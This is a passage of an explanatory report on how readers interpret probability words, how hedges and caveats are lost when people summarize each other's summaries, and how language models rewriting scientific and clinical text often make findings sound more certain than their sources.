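Overlap is the part that the reader's range and the official range share, divided by the whole span they cover. If a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1 to 15%, and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two share 10 points out of 19, or 53%. A narrow range gets a low score even if it lies entirely inside the official one, so this measure penalizes precise answers. Dividing the shared part by the reader's range alone raises the scores for every format, but the differences between formats stay the same.

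Just under half of the people with the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements. No larger a share used the pop-up, although the instructions pointed it out. Among people who used these aids at least once, the overlap was 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up, far below the 66% for numbers in the sentence.

These readers' answers shifted towards 50% only for "very likely" and "very unlikely". On average, they put "likely" at 73% and "unlikely" at 29%, both slightly further from 50% than the middle of the official range for each term.

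In another experiment, all 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, looked at NATO's scale just before reading an invented forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. The forecast used a word, a numerical range, or both. Among those who got only a word, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were practically the same, at about 50%.

Half of the people in the word-only group had seen the key with its numbers removed. Their best estimates were no worse than those of people who had seen the complete key.

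About one in nine of the word-only readers answered 50% and gave no range around it, while almost nobody in the other groups did. Some people may not translate probability words into numbers. The forecast also contained the word "half", which may have led readers who had no other number to go on to answer 50%. Without the people who answered 50%, the medians for both words fell inside NATO's ranges.

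Readers understood a probability range as well without a word as with one. Adding a word can even make their estimates less accurate. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) found that people overestimated the risk of side effects from a cancer treatment much more when they read "common" next to "up to 1 in 10" than when they read only the number.

### Scales built from readers' answers

Committees of experts usually choose the numbers on official scales, but Ho and colleagues derived them from how readers already understood the words. They asked Americans for the lowest, highest and best number for each of four IPCC terms. They used the answers to work out how well each number fitted each term, and set the boundary between two terms where the second began to fit better than the first.

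An alternative to the IPCC's scale put "very likely" at 75 to 100%, "likely" at 40 to 75%, "unlikely" at 15 to 40% and "very unlikely" at 0 to 15%. Between 40 and 50% of British and Australian readers' best estimates fell inside these ranges, compared with about 26% for the IPCC's own.

Ho and colleagues derived a scale from 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. It captured 79% of the British analysts' judgements, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the British scale. For most phrases, the British analysts' understanding was closer to the American scale than to the British one.

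Some of the improvement is automatic, because an estimate is more likely to fall within the new range for "very likely", 75 to 100%, than within 90 to 100%. The new ranges also cause problems for writers. "Likely" now includes chances of 40%, which hardly anyone would accept in a briefing, because the four terms didn't include one for an even chance. "Very unlikely" covers both 1% and 14%, and an executive deciding whether to run a chemical plant would want to know which it was.

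People may not have enough words for the extremes. A scale can assign 80 to 95% to "very likely" and 95 to 99% to "almost certainly", but the Canadian analysts did not make that distinction on their own. Their best-fitting numbers for the two phrases averaged 83% and 84%. They also placed "remote chance" slightly above "very unlikely".

### How good the evidence is

All these scales measure likelihood, not how much evidence supports the estimate. Suppose one engineer tests four pumps of a new design and three last a year, while another tests 400 pumps of an old design and 300 last a year. From these tests alone, both would estimate a 75% chance that the next pump lasts a year, and call that "likely". If the next four pumps of each design fail within a year, the first engineer's estimate falls to 38% (3 in 8), while the second's falls to 74% (300 in 404). The claim about the new design was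 poorly supported, and an executive who knew this might have paid for more tests before ordering a thousand of the new pumps.

In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency, tried reporting the probability that a judgement was right separately from analysts' confidence in the source material. Analysts gave the probability as a percentage and their confidence as a letter. A history published by the CIA traces the experiment partly to White House dissatisfaction with the intelligence it was getting. The DIA later dropped the scheme.

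American analysts now grade their confidence as high, moderate or low. The National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff, examined these grades in a 2019 paper and pointed out that likelihood and confidence are related. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But it makes no sense to say with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, because evidence that weak could not justify near-certainty.

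Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Senior readers had complained that they couldn't tell what such sentences meant. The rule did not end the confusion, according to NIU. Agencies still disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level and were issuing new guidance as late as December 2018. Most reports also seemed to default to "moderate", so the rating gave readers little information.

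IPCC authors use two scales, one for likelihood and one for confidence. They rate confidence from very low to very high according to how strong the evidence is and how far scientists agree. Under IPCC guidance, they should give a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high, but they don't always do this. For example, the fifth assessment report calls it "very unlikely", with medium confidence, that the climate's long-term response to a doubling of carbon dioxide exceeds 6°C.

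Kause and colleagues asked IPCC authors what range of probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely" when each came with high or medium confidence. The official range for each term is the same at every confidence level. For "likely", 50% of the authors' ranges fell inside the official range with high confidence, but only 18% did with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. Lower confidence made the authors' ranges wider and moved them towards 50%.

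Giving a range that goes below 66% is not necessarily a mistake, because an author may read "likely, medium confidence" as "we think at least 66%, but we could be wrong." But Kause and colleagues also cite interviews by Janzwood (2020) in which some IPCC authors treated the likelihood and confidence scales as interchangeable, while others regarded confidence as a separate judgment of the quality of the likelihood estimate.

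If authors differ in this way, readers can easily discount a finding twice. Suppose an author thinks a claim is very likely but writes "likely" because the evidence is thin, then adds "medium confidence" for the same reason. A reader who lowers the probability again because of the medium confidence will end up with a probability well below the one the author believed.

### Objections to printing the numbers

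From 2004 to 2011, Barnes ran a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit in which analysts added figures such as "1/10" to their probability words. Like Kent's "poets", members of the unit worried about false precision. According to Barnes, whose account Wintle and colleagues report, the analysts were most wary of percentages, but they got used to the numbers and paid more attention to their estimates as a result. Barnes was promoting the scheme, so his account is weaker evidence than the experiments.

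A range avoids some of the false precision of a single figure, but readers can misread what it describes. In "likely (55 to 80%)", the range defines the word "likely". A reader could easily take it for the analyst's own estimate of this event's probability, which might be 60 to 65%. Budescu recommends that IPCC authors always print a range and narrow it where their evidence allows. That would give readers more information, but they would need some way to tell an author's estimate from the word's standard range.

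People can also take a number from a report and leave out its assumptions. Kent's office worried about this when it had to produce tables of how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons it had not yet built. It overprinted the tables in red with an instruction not to use them without the full written warnings. None of the trials tested whether people omit caveats more often from numbers than from words. A word can lose its caveats just as easily, and "likely" without the scale that defines it is harder to interpret than "55 to 80%".

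Trials have repeatedly confirmed the objection that readers ignore the key to these scales. This is a reason to put the numbers in the sentence instead of in a table, footnote or pop-up.

When a sentence includes the number, asking trial participants what the author meant partly tests whether they can copy the number. Most participants were members of the public answering online, and none had to act on their answers. An executive who reads "likely (55 to 80%)" will probably know what the analyst meant, but no trial shows that the executive will make a better decision.

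### When the word is gone

A scale applies only to probability words that are still in the text. In the hijacking example, the slide said "Likely to hold in real use", and an executive could have looked up "likely" on the scale. The manager's sentence, "The new model fixes the hijacking problem", has no probability word to look up.

An official scale may even make the loss worse. Kent wanted estimators to state what they knew for certain as plain fact and to attach a probability word to everything else. Readers who know that an organization follows this rule will reasonably take a sentence without a probability word as fact, even if someone has cut the word from it.

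The effect of shortening a term depends on the scale. If a writer cuts "very unlikely" to "unlikely" under Directive 203, the stated chance rises from 5–20% to 20–45%, and the sentence becomes false. Under the IPCC's scale, the shorter version is less informative but still true, because anything below 10% is also below 33%. The IPCC's overlapping ranges, which confuse readers, therefore offer some protection against careless editing.

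Summarizers who are short of space may cut the numbers in brackets, since the sentence reads well without them. In Wintle and colleagues' trial, the best estimates of readers given only the word fell inside the official range 59% of the time, compared with 82% for readers who also saw the numbers. Directive 203 puts confidence in a different sentence from likelihood, so a summarizer can also delete the warning that the evidence is thin without changing the wording of the forecast.

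## Experiments in which people summarize each other's summaries

Experimenters can test how much of a finding remains after several people shorten it in turn. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published studies in which each person in a chain retold the previous person's version of a story. Messages usually get shorter in such chains, so the last version alone doesn't show whether the shortening or the repeated rewriting caused any loss or distortion.

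### Chains and controls

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) separated the two causes in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*. They took 16 abstracts from *New England Journal of Medicine* papers on vaccination, breast cancer, heart disease and nutrition that blogs and news sites had discussed widely. Each abstract started eight chains of summaries. In each chain, an online worker cut the abstract from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, a second worker cut that summary to 500 without seeing the abstract, and others continued to 250, 125 and 64. Sixty-four characters is about ten words, roughly the length of the slide in the hijacking example.

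Other workers wrote control summaries directly from the full abstract, eight for each abstract at each length. A 125-character control is as short as a 125-character chain summary, so the summary effect applies to both. But the chain summary comes from a text that three other people have already rewritten, so any difference between the two is the telephone effect. Suppose that, at some length, 60% of controls and 35% of chain summaries gave the conclusion correctly. Shortening would then account for 40 of the 65 percentage points lost, and rewriting for the other 25.

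This subtraction gives a net figure, because a worker late in a chain inherits other people's mistakes but also gets a short, plain text that is easier to summarize than a page of medical jargon. If the harm and the help were equal, the measured telephone effect would be zero. The researchers could have isolated rewriting more directly by asking everyone to rephrase the text at the same length, but workers could then have copied it.

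To score the summaries, the researchers listed the main facts in each abstract, such as the number of participants, what the study measured and what it concluded. Three workers judged whether a summary captured each fact fully, captured only its essence, missed it or contradicted it. The workers disagreed in a third of cases, and the researchers reviewed the judgements themselves.

### Damage to the conclusion

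The largest loss of accuracy was in the study's conclusion, which chain summaries stated correctly about 25 percentage points less often than controls of the same length. Chain summaries also contradicted the source more often, relative to controls, as the texts got shorter.

Of the facts that 64-character chain summaries captured fully, 29% were about the participants and only 4% were conclusions, compared with 14% and 13% in the controls. Someone who has only a short summary to work from presumably finds it hard to tell which parts of the original study mattered.

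Workers were also more likely to lose a conclusion that was still in their source text if that text was another worker's summary rather than the abstract. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the conclusion is easier to understand in the abstract because the abstract gives the reasons for it, while a summary may give only the conclusion.

Some people who had read the whole abstract also got its main point wrong. Of the contradictions in the 64-character summaries, 59% in the chains and 82% in the controls concerned the conclusion.

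One of the chains began with a study of coffee and mortality among 229,119 men and 173,141 women. Coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death than other people, but a lower one after adjustment for differences such as smoking. The second summary in the chain mistyped the number of women as 173,131 and replaced "mortality" with "risk of death". The third left out that the study had looked at particular causes of death as well as deaths overall. None of these changes would matter much to an executive, but the last summary contradicted the study's conclusion.

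The direction of the result depended on the adjustment for smoking, but a writer short of space might well cut it because it looks like a technical qualification. Even the researchers' own list of facts is slightly wrong, because it gives the conclusion as lower mortality "in non-smokers". Adjusting for smoking means comparing people with similar smoking habits, including smokers.

### Good summaries and kept phrases

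Facts survived better when someone in the chain wrote a good summary. At each step, the researchers picked the one of eight summaries that fully captured the most facts, then examined the summary the next worker wrote from it. These next summaries preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as controls did, so a good summary can be a better source than the original. They did not do so for the study's conclusion or the basic description of what it tested, which are what an executive most needs. The researchers could identify the best summary only because people had checked all eight against the abstract. An organization that writes one summary and doesn't check it could just as easily get the worst, which clearly harmed the summaries that followed.

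Keeping the original's wording also helped. The researchers had marked key phrases in each abstract, such as "mortality" or "229,119". They paired summaries of the same abstract that were equally long and captured the facts about equally well, but kept different numbers of key phrases. In the later steps of the chains, the summaries with more key phrases lost less when the next worker shortened them, but there was little difference in the early steps.

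The workers chose whether to copy or paraphrase, so those who kept more phrases may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful. The researchers marked phrases about participants, treatments and outcomes, but not hedges. The experiment didn't test whether "English only" lasts longer if each writer repeats it word for word, though an analyst might reasonably guess that it does.

Key phrases can also outlast the facts they belonged to. The more steps a key phrase had survived, the more likely it was to survive the next, perhaps because some phrases are the kind that everyone keeps, whereas facts became less likely to survive each further step. A ten-word summary may therefore still contain "coffee" and "mortality" after it has lost the relation between them. The earlier calculation, which assumed that every rewriter kept a caveat with probability 0.8, thus underestimated the survival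 of phrases late in a chain and overestimated that of facts.

### Passing on a risk in conversation

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment in which people passed on information in open conversation, whereas the medical summarizers worked from a text to a target length. There were 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read press articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a widely used and controversial antibacterial agent, then told the second person about it, who told the third, and so on. The messages got shorter even though nobody set a length limit. There were no controls, so this experiment can't separate the telephone effect from the summary effect.

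In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the last, all distorted. People along the chain also added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end.

Across all the chains, the risk that a piece of information would disappear was high at the first two positions and then settled at about 20% per step. The type of information did not significantly affect this risk. Messages from different chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of what the first speaker in one chain mentioned was missing from the first speaker's message in another. By the tenth position, the share had risen to 87%, so two executives at the ends of two such chains would have heard largely different accounts of the same articles.

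The overall tone of the message, alarming or reassuring, lasted better than its content. Reassuring sentences disappeared faster than worrying ones. Speakers who thought triclosan riskier tended to drop the reassuring points and play up the worrying ones, and those who thought it less risky tended to do the reverse. The correlation between a speaker's opinion and how much they changed the balance was only 0.25, so opinion accounts for about 6% of the variation between speakers. Moussaïd and colleagues used opinions that people reported after the experiment, and the conversations may have shaped those opinions.

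In a later experiment, reported in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) measured 146 people's opinions before having them read articles about triclosan and write a message informing one other person. The experiment was mainly about stress, so half of the participants had just done a stressful public-speaking task. The more concerned people had been before reading the articles, the more negative their messages were, with a correlation of 0.29. The messages were also more opinionated than the articles. Neutral sentences made up 55% of the articles but 44% of the messages from people who had not done the stressful task. Some neutral sentences may have been caveats and others background, but Popovic and colleagues did not distinguish them.

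On average, listeners in the triclosan chains shifted their opinion a little under halfway towards the message they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues built a computer simulation from these results. When everyone in a simulated chain started out worried, even a balanced message soon turned alarming. The same process could make a message more reassuring in a company where everyone between the analyst and the executive expects the product to be safe, although no experiment has tested this in that setting.

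### How certain the message sounds

The medical and triclosan experiments did not measure how certain the messages sounded. None of the eight facts listed for the coffee study concerns the strength of the evidence. A worker could have changed "coffee drinkers had lower mortality" to "coffee prevents early death" and still received credit for the conclusion. The 25-point loss therefore measures missing or incorrect conclusions, but not inflated certainty.

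No published experiment appears to have passed a hedged finding through a chain of several people and measured the certainty expressed at each step, though researchers have had language models rewrite text in chains. The closest human evidence comes from a study by Graeber and colleagues in which people retold economic forecasts. A single retelling removed about nine-tenths of the difference in perceived reliability, which left little for a second retelling to remove.

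In another version of that experiment, the original forecasts included numbers. For example, a speaker predicted a change of about 8% and claimed to be either 90% or 10% confident. About 45% of the people who retold these forecasts repeated the size of the change, and 25% repeated the confidence figure. Around half mentioned reliability in some form, more than when the forecasts had no numbers. But among listeners, the retelling still removed 89% of the difference in perceived reliability, compared with 13% of the difference in what the forecast predicted. Including numbers helps people who read the original statement, but in this experiment it did little for people who heard it retold. In a February 2026 version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues add that the loss of reliability information made listeners' later decisions substantially less efficient.

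People may also leave out a hedged detail altogether, rather than drop only the hedge. *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012) describes experiments in which people heard precise quantities mentioned in spontaneous speech. When they retold the conversation to someone else, they were less likely to report the quantities that the speaker had hedged. Such omissions can make a summary sound more certain without overstating any finding. If a report has four firm findings and four hedged ones, and the writer drops three of the hedged ones, four of the remaining five are firm, and the reader will think the project rests on better evidence than it does.

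### Crowd workers and colleagues

Staff usually know the subject better than online workers. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave their workers a quiz on each medical topic. Among those who summarized the full abstract, the best-scoring quarter lost significantly fewer facts than the worst-scoring quarter. Among those in the chains, quiz scores made no significant difference to how many facts survived, perhaps because the errors were already in the text they received. This suggests that an expert helps an organization most by writing the first summary. But the quizzes tested general health knowledge, and a good score is far from professional expertise. An engineer who reads "Hijacks down by two-thirds" may suspect that a condition is missing and check the technical report. The workers in the chains could not go back to the original, so their results apply to organizations where nobody checks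 the original.

Colleagues also share knowledge that strangers don't. A manager may leave out "English only" because the director already knows it, and an experimenter would count the omission as a loss. An executive may know that a particular analyst is always cautious, whereas the listeners in the forecast experiments could judge a speaker only from a recording. On the other hand, a product team usually has a stake in its own results, while the medical summarizers had no stake in whether coffee is healthy. The triclosan experiments suggest that people's opinions affect what they pass on.

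Most of the content disappeared in the triclosan chains even though people were free to ask questions, as staff are. Asking questions should help, but in everyday life people hardly ever ask how reliable an answer is. Graeber and colleagues used a language model to search 1,251 recordings of everyday British conversations and found 70,974 questions, of which only 102 were about how certain or reliable the answer was. Of the 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only at second hand, two were about this. Executives in a briefing may well ask more often than friends at home, since asking such questions is part of their job.

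There is little evidence on professionals. Graeber and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift tend to leave out how certain a diagnosis is, even though these doctors know the subject, can question each other and have good reason to be careful.

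## Experiments in which language models summarize hedged text

People increasingly use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to condense and rewrite text. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) describes news reports that one model condenses, another rewrites and a third reformats before anyone reads them. Models can also handle each stage of a briefing. In the hijacking example, a model could have written the technical report, the executive summary and the slide.

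In experiments, language models often change how certain a finding sounds, and most models raise the certainty more often than they lower it. They do this even though they have the whole source available as they write, whereas the people who retold economic forecasts worked from memory.

### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, define the change in certainty between a source and its rewrite as

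δ = c(rewrite) − c(source),

where c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. If δ is above zero, the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. They call the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero "certainty distortion".

How certain a text sounds (c) is hard to measure. Earlier researchers trained programs on human ratings to score one text at a time, but the scores cluster near the top of the scale. One program gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" the importance of the liver in a disease, and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it.

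Belem and colleagues therefore estimate δ directly. They give another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", and ask which communicates the main finding with greater certainty. The model chooses one of five answers, from "clearly A" to "clearly B". They ask again with the order reversed, and count the pair as a tie if the two answers favour different texts. For the scientific findings, the answers conflicted in this way for 7 to 18% of pairs, depending on the task and the model that wrote the rewrite.

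To check the automatic judge, GPT-5.4 mini, Belem and colleagues asked people the same question about 240 pairs and kept the answers of 129 participants after excluding nine. The participants agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The typical correlation between one person's answers and the average of everyone else's was 0.34, compared with 0.47 for GPT-5.4 mini. The judge thus predicts what readers think on average better than a single reader does, but it is far from exact. Its results are more trustworthy as rates over hundreds of rewrites than as judgments of individual sentences. The rates also include slight changes, which many readers would not notice.

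### A single rewrite

The models worked on 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which Belem and colleagues had picked because they were hedged. The models either paraphrased a finding or rewrote it as if for the *New York Times*, and either paraphrased an X-ray sentence or put it in plain language for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed. The last two columns give the number of rewrites that sounded more certain for each one that sounded less certain.

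| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language | Raised per lowered, science | Raised per lowered, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
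| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 was an exception, and lowered the certainty of X-ray findings more often than it raised it. Increases typically involved small changes in wording. For example, a heart outline that "appears top normal in size" became a heart that "is a normal size", which removes both the hedge and the information that the size was near the upper limit.

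The news task produced the most changes, partly because news style encourages them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote like science journalists, with openings such as "Researchers have" and verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept phrases like "We find". Belem and colleagues also applied their judge to news texts written by people about the same findings, and it detected a change in 24% of them. The comparison is rough because those writers may have known more about the research than the one sentence the models received.

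Some imbalance between rises and falls in certainty could come from the sources alone, because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative. To test this, Belem and colleagues ranked the sources by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. If lack of room were the whole explanation, models would lower the certainty of the most certain findings about as often as they raise that of the least certain ones. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the least certain scientific findings, but models lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50% of the most certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite even raised the certainty of about a fifth of the most certain findings.

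Because briefings usually condense whole documents, Belem and colleagues gave the models 500 full abstracts from 2020 to rephrase or reduce to one sentence. The certainty changed in a smaller share of the findings, 15 to 25%, but increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In whole X-ray reports, the certainty changed in only 2 to 5% of the sentences. These rates don't count findings that the model left out, including weak ones. Belem and colleagues had not checked this version of the judge against human readers, and they treat the results as preliminary.

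### Rewriting a rewrite

In another test, each model paraphrased its own paraphrase, up to five times. For the scientific findings, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase, but the X-ray sentences kept getting more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that sounded less certain than the source hardly changed. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific findings, so the models had more hedges to weaken, though Belem and colleagues do not claim this is the reason.

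The increase slowed after the first paraphrase. If every paraphrase had raised the certainty of 20% of the remaining sentences, the share after five would have been 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A share of 40% implies that each paraphrase after the first raised only about 7% of them on average. Evidently, some hedges are much easier to lose than others and tend to disappear first.

Ghafouri and Ferrara ran much longer chains, each with 100 relays. At each relay, a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains from each starting text.

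Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 items in one starting text, an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. About nine items survived in the final text, which was about 50 words long. Most of the loss came in the first 20 relays. The city's name always survived, but half the chains had lost a given hedge after one relay. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader did not restore any of the lost details.

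The half-life is based on only two hedges, a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" and the mayor's acknowledgement of concerns about other projects. Ghafouri and Ferrara infer that tentative claims reach the end of a chain without their qualification. However, the claims they tracked, such as the councilman's view that the timeline was unrealistic, disappeared just as fast, so the whole objection must often have disappeared along with its hedge. Of the people who read the final texts, 78% knew how much the city would invest and 88% knew how many residents were in favour, but only 1% could identify the councilman who had voted against the project. An executive who read such a text would learn that a popular project was going ahead but not that anyone expected it to overrun, even if no sentence in the text had become more certain.

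Disagreement faded as well. A text on data privacy attributed three views to the people who hold them, and on average fewer than one of the three survived. The model tended to replace attributions such as "one perspective emphasizes" with a general framework of factors to balance. Every chain began with a statement that each approach has drawbacks, and 59% of the final texts still included this point. Such a process removes content like Priya's objection, in the analyst's notes, that the attacks looked too much like the training data.

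### Up, or towards the middle

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested certainty separately, using ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight. The facts were the same in each, but the wording ranged from "tentative" and "speculative" to "biological certainty" and "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is absolute certainty, the versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays, all scored close to 4.4. The hedged versions rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the assertive ones fell by 1.3 to 2.6. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank by 87.5%.

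This convergence resembles what happened when people retold economic forecasts, but differs from the lopsided increase that Belem and colleagues found.

The source texts were different. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote half of theirs to sound confident or more than confident, whereas few published findings contain phrases like "mathematical fact". A model that tends towards moderate certainty would tone such texts down, but it would mostly raise the certainty of real findings that were carefully hedged. That can't explain everything, since some models strengthened findings that were already very certain.

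The tasks also differed in how much the model could cut. A model that passes on only the important parts of a text can drop "undeniably" as easily as "perhaps", which makes very confident and very hedged texts more alike. A model paraphrasing a single sentence can drop little, so more depends on its choice of verb, and the news task favoured strong verbs.

The measures differ too. Belem and colleagues counted how many rewrites changed in each direction, while Ghafouri and Ferrara measured how far the average moved. Many small increases and a few large decreases would look like inflation on the first measure and could look like no change on the second. Ghafouri and Ferrara also used only one model, and the five models Belem and colleagues compared did not all behave alike.

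Both experiments suggest that a carefully hedged technical finding will probably sound more certain after rewriting, but they differ on what happens to an overconfident one. An executive might welcome a process that tones down overconfident reports, but convergence can hide differences in evidence even when the average level of certainty doesn't change. The ten versions in the experiment described the same facts, so their hedges carried no information, but in an organization one team writes "tentative" and another writes "proven" because they have different evidence. If both reports score 4.4 for certainty after rewriting, the executive can't tell which team to rely on.

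Readers are unlikely to notice the change. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either the original or the relayed version of a hedged text and of an assertive text. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated both relayed versions as more credible than the originals. They also rated the level of confidence as more appropriate, by 1.0 point for the hedged text and 0.8 for the assertive one.

### Diagnoses and conditions

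Changes in certainty matter most when someone acts on the wording. A doctor may order another scan after reading "possible pneumonia" but start treatment after reading "pneumonia". Du, Lu and Qu collected 1,200 clinical documents for *Possible or Definite?* (2026) and marked 9,184 places where a phrase such as "possible", "likely" or "no evidence of" applied to a condition. Three models released in 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) then summarized the documents for another clinician or rewrote them for patients.

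Most of the rewritten documents lost roughly half or more of the conditions. Of the conditions that remained, 34 to 46% kept their original level of certainty, 38 to 45% became definite statements, and about 1 to 2% became more hedged. The rewrites scored about 82% on a standard automatic measure of how closely a rewrite matches its source, whether or not the models had instructions to preserve uncertainty, so an organization that checks its summaries with that measure would miss the problem.

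The figure of two in five may be too high. Du and colleagues labeled the documents using fixed rules and lists of phrases, and a human check found 82% of the labels correct. Such rules can miss a hedge that a model has reworded. Also, more than a third of the marked phrases were plain denials such as "no" or "negative for", which express no uncertainty. Belem and colleagues, whose judge compared whole sentences, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of X-ray sentences when it paraphrased them. It produced definite statements in the clinical documents at about twice that rate, but those documents were much longer and the tasks required more rewriting.

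A summary can also keep a finding's hedges but drop the conditions under which it holds. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models from 2023 to 2025, including DeepSeek and several versions of GPT, Claude and LLaMA. They checked whether the summaries broadened claims by dropping a restriction on who or what a claim covers, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a description into a recommendation.

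In one case, a trial found that a weekly drug at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added the word "safe". Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broadened claims still contained words such as "may" or "suggests". Counting hedges would therefore miss this kind of loss, including the loss of "English-language web pages" from the slide.

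Six of the ten models produced broad conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Some of the changes they counted are harmless, since a writer may put a result in the present tense without meaning to generalize it.

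None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in that experiment, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggested using Claude for scientific summaries. A year later, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of three-quarters of the findings it rewrote as news. These results don't conflict, because the models, tasks and measures were all different, but a model's success at preserving one kind of caveat is a poor predictor of its success with another.

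### Turning words into numbers

Someone drafting a briefing may have to replace a number with a word, as the writer of the technical report did with "70%". Petridis and colleagues tested whether models attach the same numbers to probability words as people do. They asked each of 19 models ten times what probability each of eleven words conveyed, and compared the answers with the human averages compiled by Mosteller and Youtz.

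On average, the models ranked the probability words in the same order as people and agreed with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other words, the models gave somewhat higher probabilities than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at 37%. If a model with this upward shift writes "unlikely" for a chance slightly higher than people usually mean by that word, readers will underestimate the risk.

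Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 123 people interpreted 17 expressions of uncertainty. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12, so the newer model was no closer to human readings. For "likely", GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether a model is consistent with itself. They gave it a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word that fitted, and then separately asked what number that word meant. Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited number of words. If it divides the scale evenly among k words, each covers 100/k points, and the average distance from the middle of that range is a quarter of its width, or 25/k. With seven words, about as many as official scales have, even a perfectly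 consistent model would be off by 3.6 points on average.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error, at 4.5 points. It used 15 distinct values, so about 1.7 points of that error were unavoidable. Four small models did worst, with average errors of 26 to 28 points, which is more than the 25 points they would have got by answering "50" every time.

GPT-5.4 nano was one of those four, yet it changed the certainty of fewer sentences than any other model in the main comparison by Belem and colleagues. Interpreting a hedge and preserving it seem to be largely separate abilities. Du and colleagues found the reverse case in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which picked the right one of five levels 78% of the time when asked directly how certain a clinical phrase was. When it rewrote the documents without special instructions, however, it preserved the level of fewer than half the conditions it kept. Similarly, people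 who retold the economic forecasts remembered how reliable a forecast was but didn't pass that information on.

### Possible causes

Shortening explains only part of the increase in certainty. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the source, but the problem persisted in rewrites within one word of the source's length. When several of the models rewrote findings as news, about half of the rewrites in this length range sounded more certain.

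Chance does not appear to explain the changes in certainty. A model normally picks each word at random from the few most likely, so it might happen to pick a stronger one. Belem and colleagues reran the tests with this randomness switched off, so that the models always chose the most likely word. If chance had caused the changes, they would have become rarer. Instead, they became 9 to 20% more common, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty.

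Belem and colleagues found little evidence that models strengthen the claims they say they agree with and weaken the ones they say they disagree with. They asked the models how far they agreed with each scientific finding and compared the answers with how its certainty had changed. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and in the opposite direction to the one such a bias would produce.

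The remaining explanations concern training. Models learn from news stories, which often leave out hedges, and from radiology reports, which use them carefully to show degrees of certainty. They may reproduce the habits of whichever kind of writing a task resembles. That would explain why the rate of changes is high in news rewrites and lower for X-rays. It fits less well with the many changes in plain paraphrases of scientific findings, since scientists routinely hedge.

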